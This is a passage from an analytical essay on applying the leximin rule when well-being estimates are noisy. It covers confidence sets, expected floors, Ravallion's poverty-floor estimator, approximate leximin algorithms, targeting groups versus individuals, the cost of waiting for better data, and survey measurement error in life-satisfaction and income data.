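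For five people whose estimates have independent normal errors with the same standard error $s$, two estimates must differ by about $3.86s$ before we can order them. If $s$ is 8, this is 31 points. We can then rank Carla, at 29, as worse off than Dev, at 62, and Ewa, at 66, but Ana, Ben and Carla could each be the worst-off. Approximate maximin did not decide among these three either. If $s$ is 10, which is closer to the actual errors in the table, the required difference is 39 points and even Ewa could be the worst-off. Separating Ana from Ben, whose true levels are four points apart, would require a standard error of about 1.

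Unlike shrinkage, confidence sets do not hide poorly measured people. Nearly all of the ten people assessed by phone would stay in the set of possible worst-off people, because the agent knows too little to exclude them. The agent could interview the people in the set again or include them in a lottery. But the set doesn't determine whom to help, and it gets larger the less the agent knows.

### The lowest expected level and the expected lowest level

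An agent willing to assign probabilities can calculate each person's chance of being the worst-off. It draws a possible true level for everyone from the distributions that the estimates imply, repeats this thousands of times, and counts how often each person comes last. The same draws give the expected floor, which is the average of the lowest level in each draw. Both calculations differ from finding the person with the lowest expected level.

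The agent can give ten points to either Hana or Ivo, whose levels are both uncertain. Hana has a 60% chance of being at 20 and a 40% chance of being at 60. Ivo is equally likely to be at 30 or 34, independently of Hana. In the last column of the table, Hana's low level is 26 instead of 20.

| | Hana's low level is 20 | Hana's low level is 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Hana's expected level | 36 | 39.6 |
| Ivo's expected level | 32 | 32 |
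| Chance that Hana is worse off | 60% | 60% |
| Expected floor if Hana gets the points | 30.8 | 32.0 |
| Expected floor if Ivo gets the points | 28.8 | 32.4 |

In both cases, Ivo has the lower expected level, but Hana is more likely to be the worst-off. The expected floor is highest if the agent helps Hana in the first case and Ivo in the second. When Hana's low level is 26, she is at most eight points below Ivo, so part of her ten points would lift her past him without raising the floor further.

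These differences also matter when the agent compares whole policies. Suppose two equally good options each affect 100 people, and the true floor averages −2.51 in both. The agent's estimates have a reliability of 0.8 in one option and 0.2 in the other. The well-measured option looks better on the lowest raw estimate, as the previous section showed. But the lowest shrunken estimates average −2.24 and −1.12 respectively, which makes the poorly measured option look better. The expected floor averages −2.51 for both, so it is the right figure for this comparison, provided that the error model is correct.

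Expected levels and expected floors require more information than leximin does. Averaging over possible levels treats a gain of ten points as equally important wherever it occurs on the scale, whereas leximin uses only the order of the levels. If we replaced every level in the table's last column by its logarithm, the order would stay the same, but helping Hana would give the higher expected floor. Only the chance of being the worst-off would stay the same after such a change, but it doesn't reflect how far below everyone else a person might be.

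### Ravallion's estimate of the floor

Sometimes an agent needs to know how low the floor is but not who is there, for instance to check whether a policy has raised it. Ravallion designed his estimator for this. It averages the low recorded figures, weighting each by the probability that it is the floor.

He assumes that one of the recorded figures equals the floor, and that people's consumption levels are independent. No figure above a cut-off $y^*$ can be the floor. Below the cut-off, a lower figure is more likely to be the floor but is never certain to be. He gives these probabilities a specific form,

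$$\phi(y_i) = k\left(1 - \frac{y_i}{y^*}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \ge 1,$$

where $k$ makes them add up to 1. The estimated floor is then:

$$\hat{F} = \sum_{y_i \le y^*} \phi(y_i)\,y_i = y^*\left(1 - \frac{P_{\alpha+1}}{P_\alpha}\right).$$

Here $P_\alpha$ is a standard poverty measure, the sum of $(1 - y_i/y^*)^\alpha$ over everyone below the cut-off, divided by the total population. For $\alpha = 1$, the estimate therefore needs only two poverty statistics, both of which the World Bank publishes.

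Suppose three people consume $0.50, $0.75 and $1.00 a day and the cut-off is $1.25. With $\alpha = 1$ the weights are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the estimated floor is about $0.67. With $\alpha = 2$ the lowest figure gets more weight and the estimate falls to $0.61.

Ravallion's main estimate for developing countries from 1981 to 2011 also happens to be $0.67, with a 95% confidence interval from $0.47 to $0.87. Using $\alpha = 2$ lowers it to $0.60. He compared the main estimate with another researcher's estimate of the cost of 2,100 calories a day and a few other essentials, which was also $0.67. He also fitted a line through 609 national poverty lines, which implied a poverty line of $0.66 for a country with no consumption. Both checks support the rough size of the estimate, but neither measures how the poorest people live.

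Ravallion's conclusion that the floor hardly rose is more open to dispute. Over the same thirty years, the number of people below $0.87 a day fell from 1,317 million to 423 million, while the estimated floor rose by only nine cents. But if the cut-off is always set at the poorest 20% of the population, the floor starts at $0.37 in 1981 and almost doubles. Ravallion prefers a fixed dollar cut-off because he finds it implausible that the same share of people would live at the floor in a rich society as in a poor one. His conclusion is also supported by his finding that consumption gains were close to zero for the very poorest percentiles.

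With this method, the estimated floor can fall when somebody becomes better off, a flaw that matters for choosing policies. If the person at $1.00 rises to $1.20, their weight shrinks and the estimate falls from $0.67 to $0.62. An agent that maximised this estimate would count the change as harmful, although nobody has lost anything. The same effect may have held down Ravallion's trend, since a great many people moved up towards or past the cut-off in those years.

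Ravallion's argument that lower figures are more likely to be the floor is also incomplete. He multiplies together each person's probability of living above a given figure, which gives the probability that everyone lives above it. That probability is highest at zero, whether or not anyone lives at zero. The assumption may well be reasonable, but the calculation does not establish it. Ravallion also points out that he ignores deaths and births. If the poorest people die sooner, the floor among the survivors can rise without anybody's life improving.

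### Leximin with a tolerance

At the end of the previous section, an agent had to choose between an option that gives two people 20 and 30 and one that gives them 20 and 60. Noise in its estimates of the two 20s made the choice close to random. One remedy is to treat the options' lowest values as tied when they are almost equal, but such a rule is hard to define well.

Hartman, Hassidim and colleagues (2023), in *Leximin Approximation*, reject two simple definitions of an approximately optimal outcome under leximin. The first accepts any outcome whose levels, sorted from lowest to highest, are each at least 90% of the corresponding level in the leximin optimum. If the optimum is (1, 2, 3), this definition accepts (0.9, 1.8, 2.7) even when (0.9, 1000, 1000) is available. The second requires each level to be at least 90% of the highest achievable at that place when the lower places may drop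 by 10%. This rejects (0.9, 1.8, 2.7), but it also rejects the optimum itself, because its second level is 2 and the definition requires 900, which is 90% of the achievable 1000.

Their own definition compares outcomes in pairs. Write $u_{(k)}$ and $v_{(k)}$ for the sorted levels of outcomes $u$ and $v$. Then $v$ is substantially better than $u$ if there is a place $k$ with

$$v_{(k)} > \frac{1}{\alpha}\left(u_{(k)} + \varepsilon\right)$$

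and $v$ is at least as good as $u$ at every lower place. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets a proportional tolerance and $\varepsilon$ an absolute one. An outcome is approximately optimal if no other is substantially better.

For example, exact leximin chooses (2, 20, 30) over (1, 40, 60) and (1, 10, 15). With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0$, (1, 40, 60) also becomes acceptable, since its minimum is half the highest possible minimum. But (1, 10, 15) is not acceptable, because (1, 40, 60) has the same minimum and a second-lowest level four times as high.

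Hartman and colleagues wanted a definition for computers that solve optimisation problems inexactly. A common leximin algorithm raises everyone's level together until somebody cannot go higher, fixes that person's level, and continues with the others. If two people share one unit, both should stop at 0.5. But if the computer returns 0.49, either person could still reach 0.51, so the algorithm fixes nobody's level and may never stop.

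They use an algorithm that always stops. It maximises the lowest level, then uses the sum of the two lowest levels to improve the second, and continues upwards. If each step is accurate to within $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$, the final outcome is approximately optimal with tolerances

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{1 - \alpha + \alpha^2} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\varepsilon}{1 - \alpha + \alpha^2},$$

however many people there are. Steps that achieve 90% of the optimum give a final factor of 0.89. This guarantee covers errors in the optimisation, but not errors in the levels of well-being that the agent enters.

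Henzinger and colleagues, who call the rule leximax, do consider errors in the levels. Under their main definition, an outcome is acceptable unless another one raises some place by more than $\varepsilon$ without lowering any worse-off place. Errors much smaller than $\varepsilon$ can make an unacceptable outcome seem acceptable. Let $\varepsilon$ be 0.01 and the options be (0.1000, 0.2), (0.1001, 0.8) and (0.1100, 0.2). The option (0.1000, 0.2) is unacceptable, because (0.1001, 0.8) raises the second place by 0.6 without lowering the first. Now suppose that the agent mistakes 0.1001 for 0.0999. The gain at the second place now seems to lower the first, so the agent judges (0.1000, 0.2) acceptable. An error of 0.0002 has led the agent to accept an option that leaves the better-off group 0.6 lower and helps nobody.

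Henzinger and colleagues also prove a guarantee for estimates that are all within $\delta$ of the truth. An option is acceptable for the true levels with tolerance $\varepsilon$ if, in the estimates, every alternative that gains more than $\varepsilon - 2\delta$ at some place loses more than $2\delta$ at a lower one. This holds because the errors can change any difference by at most $2\delta$.

Such an option may not exist. For example, none exists when $\varepsilon = 0.04$ and $\delta = 0.01$, which make both thresholds 0.02, and the options are (0, 0.62), (0.01, 0.58), (0.02, 0.54) and (0.03, 0.50). Moving from (0.03, 0.50) to (0.02, 0.54) gains 0.04 at the second place and loses only 0.01 at the first, which rules out (0.03, 0.50). In the same way, (0.01, 0.58) rules out (0.02, 0.54), and (0, 0.62) rules out (0.01, 0.58). Finally, (0.03, 0.50) rules out (0, 0.62) because it is 0.03 higher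 at the first place.

Another of their procedures always gives an answer. It keeps the options whose floors are within $\varepsilon$ of the highest floor, then, among those, the options whose second-lowest levels are within $\varepsilon$ of the highest, and so on. Errors of up to $\delta$ have the same effect as letting the tolerance vary between $\varepsilon - 2\delta$ and $\varepsilon + 2\delta$. With a tolerance of one point, the agent chooses 20 and 60 in the earlier example, where the estimates for the two 20s were 19.6 and 20.3. But the true floor can be up to $\varepsilon + 2\delta$ lower than the best one available, so the agent gives the worst-off less priority than leximin does.

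Tolerances work well for small errors with a known limit, but survey errors are often too large. Among a hundred independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, there is a 5% chance that at least one is larger than 3.5 points in either direction. To be confident of recognising true ties, the agent would need a tolerance of about seven points. If the true levels also have a standard deviation of 1 point, the best-off of the hundred people is about five points above the worst-off, so the agent would treat everyone as tied.

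Another way to relax the rule is to average over several of the lowest places. In *Pessimistic Evaluation*, Diaz (2024) uses leximin to compare search and recommendation systems by how well they serve their worst-served users. He suggests a smoothed version that compares the averages of the $k$ lowest levels and, if they tie, moves up one place at a time. With $k = 1$ this is leximin, and with $k = n$ it ranks systems by their average. For any $k$ above 1, it ranks (0, 0.25, 0.25) above (0.1, 0.1, 0.1), so gains to others can outweigh a loss to the worst-off, as in Sakamoto's generalised leximin.

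Smoothing makes the result less dependent on one unlucky estimate, but much of the winner's curse remains. With a hundred people and a reliability of one half, the lowest estimate is on average 1.0 points below the lowest true level. The average of the ten lowest estimates is still about 0.7 points below the average of the ten lowest true levels.

### Helping groups instead of individuals

Random errors largely cancel out in the average of a large group. If the estimates for 400 pupils have independent errors with a standard deviation of 20, the error in the school's average has a standard deviation of 1. An agent can therefore identify the worst-off school much more reliably than the worst-off pupil. Rawls also defined the worst-off as a group, but for other reasons.

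*Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2024) compares two ways to spend a budget $B$ on aid. Aid raises a person's welfare by a fixed amount, up to a maximum, so aid to people already near the maximum is partly wasted. One planner pays a price $p$ to predict everyone's welfare and helps the individuals with the lowest predictions. The other makes no individual predictions and helps the units, such as schools or neighbourhoods, with the smallest share of well-off members.

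Even if the predictions are perfect, the planner who buys them has less left to spend on aid. In their simplest case, the units' shares of well-off members are evenly spaced between $\bar\rho(1 - g)$ and $\bar\rho(1 + g)$, so $g$ measures how unequal the units are. If $C$ is the cost of helping everybody, targeting units does at least as much good when

$$\frac{p}{B} \ge \bar\rho\left(1 - g\left(1 - \frac{B}{C}\right)\right).$$

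This holds even if the planner helps everyone in the chosen units. Suppose 30% of people are well-off and the budget covers a quarter of the population. With very unequal units ($g = 0.8$), targeting units is at least as good as prediction if prediction costs 12% of the budget or more. With similar units ($g = 0.2$), the threshold is about 26%.

Shirali and colleagues also tried this on American school districts, measuring welfare by household income and assuming that prediction costs 20% of the budget. Targeting districts did more good around Los Angeles and in New York State, but targeting individuals did more in Utah, where the districts are more alike.

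They measure success by total welfare, which can favor a different choice from leximin. For example, the four pupils at one school might have well-being levels of 20, 25, 30 and 35, and those at another 5, 60, 70 and 80. Giving ten points to each pupil at the first school, which has the lower average, would add 40 points to total well-being but leave the lowest level at 5. Giving ten points only to the pupil at 5 would raise the lowest level to 15 with a quarter as many points.

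More accurate averages cannot prevent this mistake, because the averages in the example are already exact. Knowing someone's district explains only the share of variation in well-being that lies between districts. If that share is 15%, the normal formula in the previous section implies that helping the 10% of the population who live in the worst-off districts reaches only about 23% of the worst-off 15% of people. Within the chosen units, Shirali and colleagues assume that local administrators exclude the members who seem best off, and they acknowledge that this may also overlook people in need.

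### Waiting for better data

More interviews would make individual estimates more accurate, but they take time. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe, 2025) studies a planner who wants to prevent a bad outcome, such as eviction or dropping out of school. Each person has a fixed probability $p$ of failing, meaning having that outcome, in each period, and those who fail leave the population. In each period, the planner observes whether each remaining person shows a warning sign, which is more likely for people with a higher $p$, and ranks people by how many signs they have shown.

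The estimate for each remaining person improves over time, but the ranking can get worse. People at very high risk are the easiest to tell apart from the rest, and they tend to leave first. The people who remain are more alike and so harder to rank. Apart from a correction that shrinks over time, the ranking can improve after period $t$ only if

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}^t(p)}{(1 - \operatorname{E}^t[p])^2} < \frac{K}{t},$$

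where $K$ is a constant, and the mean and variance are those of the people still present. The left side reflects the loss of high-risk people and the right side the benefit of another observation, which gets smaller with each period.

Delay can harm the people the planner is trying to identify. Suppose that ten pupils each have a 30% chance of dropping out every year, and ninety each have a 2% chance. After three years of observation, the planner may know very well who is at high risk, but on average between six and seven of the ten will already have dropped out.

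Shirali and colleagues also derive a latest time $t^*$ after which waiting cannot increase the total benefit of help that fully prevents failure. It is half the total number of periods plus a term that shrinks as inequality or the budget grows. They conclude that planners rarely need to wait beyond the halfway point, but this depends on how many periods there are. With a budget that covers one person in ten, the highest inequality that their measure allows, and warning signs about twice as common as failures, the extra term is about 13 periods. Over 120 months, the limit is month 73. Over twelve school years with one observation a year, it is year 19, so the theorem doesn't rule out any amount of waiting.

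In simulations based on American dropout data, it was best to spend the budget earlier when the budget was larger. Further simulations showed that it was also best to spend earlier when inequality was greater. The model assumes that a person's risk never changes without help. Shirali and colleagues expect real risks to grow more unequal over time, which would strengthen the case for acting early, but they do not recommend early or late help for any particular programme.

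Under leximin, pupils who have dropped out must still count. If an agent calculated the lowest level of well-being only from those still enrolled, that level would rise as the worst-off pupils left, and the agent might conclude that waiting had helped.

Whether to wait also depends on how likely new information is to change the decision. When Hana's low level is 20, the best choice without further information gives an expected floor of 30.8. If an interview revealed her level exactly, the agent could help her when she is at 20 and Ivo when she is at 60, which would raise the expected floor to 34.8. The interview is therefore worth up to four of the ten points. If its expense or delay would use up more than that, the agent should help Hana straight away.

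For programmes that screen many people, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues generally favour more screening over better prediction, but they find better prediction most valuable when existing predictions explain either almost nothing or almost everything. Finding the single worst-off person, as leximin requires, may well take the last gains in accuracy, which are often the most expensive.

An agent can avoid a lot of measurement by measuring again only where its uncertainty could affect the choice. Among the hundred people with unequal records, careful interviews with the ten who have phone estimates would raise the reliability of their estimates from 0.2 to 0.8. Everyone's estimate would then be equally reliable, so the raw and shrunken rankings would agree, and the ten would no longer be almost certain to be passed over.

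## Surveys of the people who report the lowest levels

The last two sections mostly used invented error sizes. Survey researchers have measured real errors by asking people the same question twice or by comparing what households report with tax records and spending. Errors near the very bottom of the distribution are often larger than elsewhere, and the bell-curve model describes them poorly.

### The same question two weeks later

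An agent looking for badly-off people could start with what they say about their own lives. By 2023, 89% of OECD countries were collecting life satisfaction data in official statistics, according to the OECD (2025).

Krueger and Schkade (2007), in *The Reliability of Subjective Well-Being Measures*, asked 229 working women in Texas on two Thursdays, two weeks apart, how satisfied they were with their lives. The four possible answers ranged from "not at all satisfied" to "very satisfied". The correlation between the two sets of answers was 0.59 (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.67), compared with 0.96 for household income. Few people's lives change much in two weeks, so the correlation for life satisfaction is a rough estimate of the measure's reliability.

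With a reliability of 0.59, the person with the lowest estimate among 100 people would have a true well-being 1.9 standard deviations below the mean on average, compared with 2.5 for the person who is truly worst off. These figures are only a rough guide, because they assume a bell curve, which four answers cannot follow, and because several people would usually tie for last place.

Passing moods explain some of the instability. Krueger and Schkade cite research in which finding a dime before filling in a questionnaire affected people's reported satisfaction with their whole lives. Averaging the answers to several questions can help. If five answers each had a reliability of 0.59 and their errors were independent, the average would have a reliability of 0.88. In earlier studies that repeated a five-question scale after two to ten weeks, the correlations between the two scores ranged from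 0.50 to 0.84. They probably fall short of 0.88 partly because a bad mood affects all five answers at once.

The correlation between two interviews can also make answers look more reliable than they are. If the true levels, systematic errors and random errors in the first section's equation are independent and have variances $\sigma_t^2$, $\sigma_b^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, the correlation between two interviews is

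$$\frac{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_b^2}{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_e^2}.$$

Reliability has only $\sigma_t^2$ in the numerator. Someone who always describes hardship stoically gives the same misleading answer twice, which raises the correlation. Krueger and Schkade think the measures are reliable enough for much existing research, particularly for comparing group averages. But leximin compares individuals, so we need to know how large these lasting errors are.

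### Using the same scale differently

Suppose Lena rates her life at 36 out of 100 and Omar rates his at 12. Both then read a description of an imaginary man's life and rate that too. Lena gives it 39 and Omar gives it 4. Lena has placed herself below the man and Omar has placed himself above him, which suggests that Lena is worse off than Omar, despite her higher rating of her own life.

Gary King and colleagues proposed this method, called anchoring vignettes, in 2004. It suits leximin because it needs only the order of the ratings. However, if Lena and Omar both rate their own lives below every life described, the order doesn't show which of them is worse off. Finding the worst-off would therefore require descriptions of very bad lives.

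The method assumes that people imagine the same life when they read a description, and that they rate it the same way they rate their own lives. The economist Angus Deaton questioned the first assumption in 2011. Some readers may feel more empathy for the man, or may be unable to imagine circumstances far from their own. Readers may also fill in missing details from their own lives. If Lena assumes the man has a loving family like hers, and Omar assumes the man is as lonely as he is himself, they are rating different lives.

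In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid this problem by adding questions that have nothing to do with well-being. They surveyed 3,358 American workers on the online platform Mechanical Turk. Besides rating nine vignettes, each person rated how dark a circle was, how curvy a line was, and how large a region was on an invented map, with three versions of each. Everyone saw the same pictures and rated them on the same 0 to 100 scale they used for their own lives.

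People who gave higher numbers to the pictures also tended to give higher numbers to their own lives, but the correlation was only 0.12, compared with 0.39 for the vignettes. The vignettes may better measure how people use the scale for well-being in particular, or people may be projecting their own lives onto them.

Benjamin and colleagues describe each person's use of the scale with two numbers. Leaving out momentary errors, person $i$'s answer is about

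$$r_i = 60 + \alpha_i + \beta_i\,(w_i - 60),$$

where $w_i$ is the average answer that people would give if they were all in person $i$'s situation. The shift $\alpha_i$ moves all of a person's answers up or down, and has a standard deviation of 7.9 points. The stretch $\beta_i$ determines how much of the scale the person uses, and is between 0.4 and 1.6 for 95% of people.

If Lena has a stretch of 0.6, Omar has a stretch of 1.6 and neither has a shift, Lena's answer of 36 corresponds to a level of 20 and Omar's answer of 12 corresponds to a level of 30. The man in the vignette is at 25. Leximin applied to the raw answers would give priority to Omar, even though Lena is ten points worse off.

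Differences in stretch have no effect at 60 and matter more the further a level is from it. By the same estimates, scale use alone would give the answers of people whose level is 60 a standard deviation of 7.9 points, compared with about 14.6 points for people at 20. Scale use is therefore an especially serious problem for finding the worst-off. However, the figure for 20 is an extrapolation, because the researchers avoided pictures and vignettes with extreme levels.

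Interviewing people again would not remove much of this error. After a median gap of seven weeks, about half of the variation in shift and nearly 90% of the variation in stretch remained.

After accounting for scale use and response errors, Benjamin and colleagues estimate that less than half of the variance in people's answers reflects real differences. About four fifths of the other variance is response error, and the rest is scale use. Only about half of this other variance comes from errors that change from one interview to the next, so if the true share were 45%, two interviews would suggest a reliability of over 70%. These figures are approximate because the researchers couldn't separately measure the response errors in the well-being questions and assumed they were the same size as those for the pictures and vignettes. They think the real errors are probably larger.

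Benjamin and colleagues think it is "unlikely to be fruitful" to correct individual answers by calculating each person's shift and stretch and undoing them. Even with 18 pictures and vignettes per person, the estimated stretch has a typical standard error of 0.27. If the estimate of Lena's stretch were too low by that much, 0.33 instead of 0.6, the correction would put her level at −13, and if it were too high by the same amount, at 32, above Omar.

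They correct averages and variances for whole populations instead. Characteristics such as age, income and education explain only 7% of the variation in shift and 14% of the variation in stretch, so most of these differences cancel out in the average of a large group. But some remain. People with full-time jobs gave higher numbers than others to pictures and vignettes near the bottom of the scale, so someone without a full-time job may appear worse off than someone with one whose circumstances are equally bad.

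### Relabelling the happiness scale

Researchers usually number the answers to a happiness question 1, 2, 3 and so on, and compare groups' averages. Bond and Lang (2019) argue in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* that such data almost never show which of two groups is happier on average.

Part of the problem is that the numbers assigned to the answers are arbitrary. Suppose people can answer "not too happy" (1), "pretty happy" (2) or "very happy" (3). In one village, all five residents answer 2. In another, two answer 1 and three answer 3. The second village has the higher average, 2.2 to 2. But perhaps "very happy" is only slightly better than "pretty happy" and should count as 2.5. The second village's average then falls to 1.9, and the ranking reverses.

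People who give the same answer may also differ in how happy they are. A common solution is to assume that happiness follows a bell curve in each group and to estimate each curve's mean and spread from the answers. Bond and Lang show that this ranks the groups reliably only if the spreads are exactly equal. Suppose that happiness $X$ in a group has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. If we measure it as $e^{cX}$ instead, for some positive $c$, everybody keeps their place in the order, but the group's average becomes

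$$e^{c\mu + c^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

The variance now raises the average, so when $c$ is large enough, a group with a lower mean and a larger spread ranks higher. For example, a group with mean 0 and variance 2.25 ranks above one with mean 0.5 and variance 1 when $c$ is above 0.8. If the group with the higher mean also has the larger spread, a function that stretches the bottom of the scale instead of the top reverses the ranking.

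Critics have mostly replied that the relabellings needed to reverse a result are often implausible. The Happier Lives Institute, a non-profit research group, argues in *The comparability of subjective scales* that there are good reasons to reject Bond and Lang's assumptions. The OECD reviewed the dispute when it updated its measurement guidelines and concluded that the data are meaningful for policy.

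In the most systematic study of this question, *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2026), Kaiser and Lepinteur found in experiments that most people treat the steps on a scale as roughly equal. They then reran the regressions in 73 economics papers on well-being, which contain about 28,000 coefficients, and calculated how unequal the steps would have to be to change each coefficient's sign. About 60% of the signs could be reversed if the steps can be any size, as long as the order of the answers is kept, and about 25% if the steps are no more unequal than the experiments suggest is plausible. The coefficients on income and unemployment had fairly robust signs but not robust relative sizes, so the data are a poor guide to how much income would make up for losing a job.

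Kaiser and Lepinteur treat the spacing of a scale and its comparability between people as separate concerns, a distinction that matters for leximin. Bond and Lang's relabellings apply the same increasing function to everyone, which leaves leximin rankings unchanged. In the example, the first village ranks higher under leximin with either set of numbers, because its lowest answer is 2 and the other village's is 1. But differences in how Lena and Omar use the scale amount to applying a separate function to each person, which can change who is worst off.

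If an agent compares groups by their averages to reduce the effect of individual errors, relabelling the answers can change which group has the higher average. The agent could compare medians instead, since the same relabelling for everyone doesn't change which group has the higher median. Shrinkage also uses the distances between answers, so relabelling can change the order it gives if some people's answers are more reliable than others'.

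The other part of Bond and Lang's argument affects leximin directly, because if thirty people answer "not at all satisfied", their answers do not show which of them is the worst-off. In 2023, Shuo Liu and Nick Netzer proposed using the time people take to respond. Kaiser and Lepinteur explain that people tend to decide faster when their true state is further from the boundary between two answers. Someone who chooses the lowest answer immediately may therefore be worse off than someone who hesitates, although people also differ in how fast they answer questions in general.

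### American households reporting under $2 a day

Many of the lowest reported incomes are wrong, even though income has advantages over life satisfaction as a survey measure. Income reports are much more stable, and money has a natural unit, so people with the same income should not report different numbers just because they use a scale differently.

Using survey data, Luke Shaefer and Kathryn Edin reported in 2013 that 1.65 million American households with children had cash incomes below $2 per person per day in a month in mid-2011. In *The Use and Misuse of Income Data and Extreme Poverty* (2019, final version 2021), Meyer, Wu and colleagues linked the same survey to tax and benefit records. In the survey, 3.6 million households of all kinds reported cash incomes below that level. The researchers replaced survey answers with records where they could, added benefits such as food and housing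 assistance, and took account of savings and other assets. More than 90% of these households were then no longer classified as being in extreme poverty. More than half of the misclassified households had incomes above the official poverty line according to the records.

Errors and omissions in reported cash income explain nearly 80% of the misclassified cases. Some people said they had worked for pay but reported no earnings, and others left out pensions or investment income. The errors went mostly in one direction, since very few households with reported incomes above $2 fell below that level in the corrected data.

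Meyer and colleagues also compared the households' living conditions, using questions about hardship, appliances and housing quality. Households that had not reported earnings, or that owned substantial assets, were about as well off as the average American household. Households lifted above $2 by food or housing benefits were worse off than people below the official poverty line, and seemed to be among the most deprived in the country.

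Correcting only some of the errors can make the ranking worse. Suppose one family has no cash income but receives $5 per person per day in food assistance, while another earns a good salary but hasn't reported it. The survey records both incomes as zero. If an agent adds the benefits but has no access to tax records, the first family rises to $5 and the second stays at zero, so leximin gives priority to the family with the salary.

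The corrected data also change which households are at the bottom. Shaefer and Edin had drawn attention to families with children, but 90% of the households that remained in extreme poverty were people living alone. Meyer and colleagues put the final rate at 0.24% of households and suspect that it is still too high, because they had no records of unemployment insurance, informal earnings and several other kinds of income. Their treatment of assets is partly a choice of standard, since a household with large savings and no income is poor only if we judge it by income rather than by what it could spend.

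### Low incomes and ordinary spending in the UK

A researcher without access to tax records can still check whether households that report very low incomes also spend very little. Brewer, Etheridge and O'Dea (2017) did this in *Why Are Households That Report the Lowest Incomes So Well-Off?*, using three decades of a British survey that covers both income and spending. Each household kept a two-week diary of its purchases and answered questions about larger bills.

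For most of the population, households with higher incomes spend more, but the relationship reverses at the bottom. In data from 2005 to 2009, adjusted for household size, households at the very bottom of the income distribution had median spending of roughly £400 a week, the same as the whole population. Median spending fell as reported income rose to about £110 a week, and increased with income above that level.

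The tick suggests that households reporting an income of £50 are richer on average than those reporting £100. If the only errors in income reports followed a bell curve, we would expect the reverse, even if neither figure was accurate. A few very large errors can produce this pattern, as the section on statistical models explained. Shrinkage that treats all reports as equally reliable would leave these households in the same wrong order.

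Brewer and colleagues considered three explanations: households might overreport their spending, underreport their income, or be spending savings and borrowed money during a bad month. In the last case, their incomes really would be low, but their standard of living would not have fallen with them.

Exaggerated spending is unlikely to be the main cause. Some surveys ask households that report spending far more than their income to explain the gap, and the answers suggest that low-income households report their spending more accurately than their income. The tick also appears in measures of living standards other than spending.

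Savings and borrowing are harder to rule out. The researchers first looked separately at people in and out of work, because a household's income usually drops very low when somebody loses a job. If temporary drops in income caused the tick, it should have mostly disappeared within each group, but it didn't. They then simulated households that have realistic falls in income and plan their spending over time. Even when the simulated households could borrow freely, which favours this explanation, the model reproduced only about 60% of the tick. With more realistic limits on borrowing, it reproduced only a small part.

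This leaves under-reported income as the main explanation. Independent evidence supports it, since British households report receiving much less in benefits in total than the government pays out. Brewer and colleagues found that this gap had grown in recent years.

Very low spending is a better sign of poverty in these data, because households that report it also tend to report low incomes. Selecting the lowest spenders still involves a winner's curse, and someone may spend little because they are frugal or bought nothing unusual during the two-week diary. The survey also captures only about two thirds of the household spending in the national accounts. Partly for this reason, Brewer and colleagues do not recommend replacing income with spending altogether when measuring poverty.

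### Zero incomes around the world

Similar problems appear in the surveys that the World Bank uses to measure global poverty. *Bottom-coding for the measurement of global poverty and inequality* (Yonzan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary conference paper, covers 1,826 household surveys from about 156 economies. In 778 of them, some people had an income or consumption of exactly zero. These people made up only 0.16% of the population on average, but over 10% in one survey. Another 457 surveys contained negative values, which can occur when a business makes a loss.

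Nobody can live while consuming nothing, so zeros in consumption surveys are almost certainly errors. A zero income can be real, but it is a poor guide to how someone lives. Yonzan and colleagues found 20 income surveys, all from upper-middle-income and high-income countries, in which the lowest percentiles had no income and for which there was a consumption survey from the same year. The corresponding percentiles of consumption, which contain the lowest consumers in each country, had a median of $2.64 per person per day, and the lowest figure was $0.84.

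A few values near zero can dominate any measure that gives the poorest a lot of weight. The World Bank's Prosperity Gap is the average factor by which people's incomes must be multiplied to reach $25 a day. For someone recorded at half a cent a day, that factor is 5,000, so one such record in a sample of a thousand adds five to the national average. Without a correction, Norway would rank as less prosperous than Egypt, whose average income is less than an eighth of Norway's. Leximin is even more sensitive, because a single record near zero would be enough to put Norway last.

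Yonzan and colleagues propose raising every value that is at least zero but below $0.25 a day to $0.25, a practice called bottom-coding. One reason for a threshold of about this size is that the cheapest diet of starchy foods with enough calories costs $0.24 a day in the country where it is least expensive. Another is that the share of people recorded below $0.25 jumps erratically between surveys and sometimes rises where the typical person is richer, which is a sign of error.

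Bottom-coding can change how leximin ranks policies. Suppose that one policy leaves three people with $0.05, $0.30 and $1 a day, and another leaves them with $0.20, $0.20 and $1. Leximin ranks the second policy higher because its worst-off person has $0.20 rather than $0.05. After bottom-coding at $0.25, the levels are $0.25, $0.30 and $1 under the first policy and $0.25, $0.25 and $1 under the second, so leximin ranks the first policy higher. For a population of fixed size, leximin now ranks higher whichever option leaves fewer people at or below the threshold, much like the headcount rule that Nebel proposed. How far below the threshold they are doesn't affect the ranking.

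Bottom-coding loses little information in Norway, where records below the threshold are probably errors, but it can lose more in the poorest countries. In a 2004 survey from the Democratic Republic of Congo, 6% of people were below $0.25 a day and 30% were below $0.50. Many of those figures may be accurate, and bottom-coding would hide differences among the people who have the highest priority under leximin. Yonzan and colleagues chose a low threshold partly to limit this effect, and they use the same threshold everywhere to keep countries comparable.

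### Comparing one measure with another

None of these studies measures true well-being. Tax records measure income, diaries measure purchases, and circle ratings show something about how a person uses a scale. Researchers can check whether two measures disagree about who is at the bottom, and can sometimes use a third to judge which is more believable, as Meyer and colleagues did with housing and hardship.

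A second measure can remove many errors if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose a survey records 2,000 households as destitute and 90% of these records are wrong, roughly as in the American study. A second measure, such as spending, identifies the 200 that are destitute and wrongly includes 2% of the other 1,800. Then 236 households are at the bottom on both measures, and 200 of them, or 85%, are truly destitute.

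In practice the improvement would be smaller. Someone who hides a second job from an interviewer may also leave out what they spend the money on, so both measures would be wrong about the same household. The second measure would also miss some of the 200. An agent that helped only people at the bottom on both measures would pass over anyone whom one measure wrongly placed higher, and that could include the worst-off person. When the measures disagree about a household, it would be safer to check again before excluding it.

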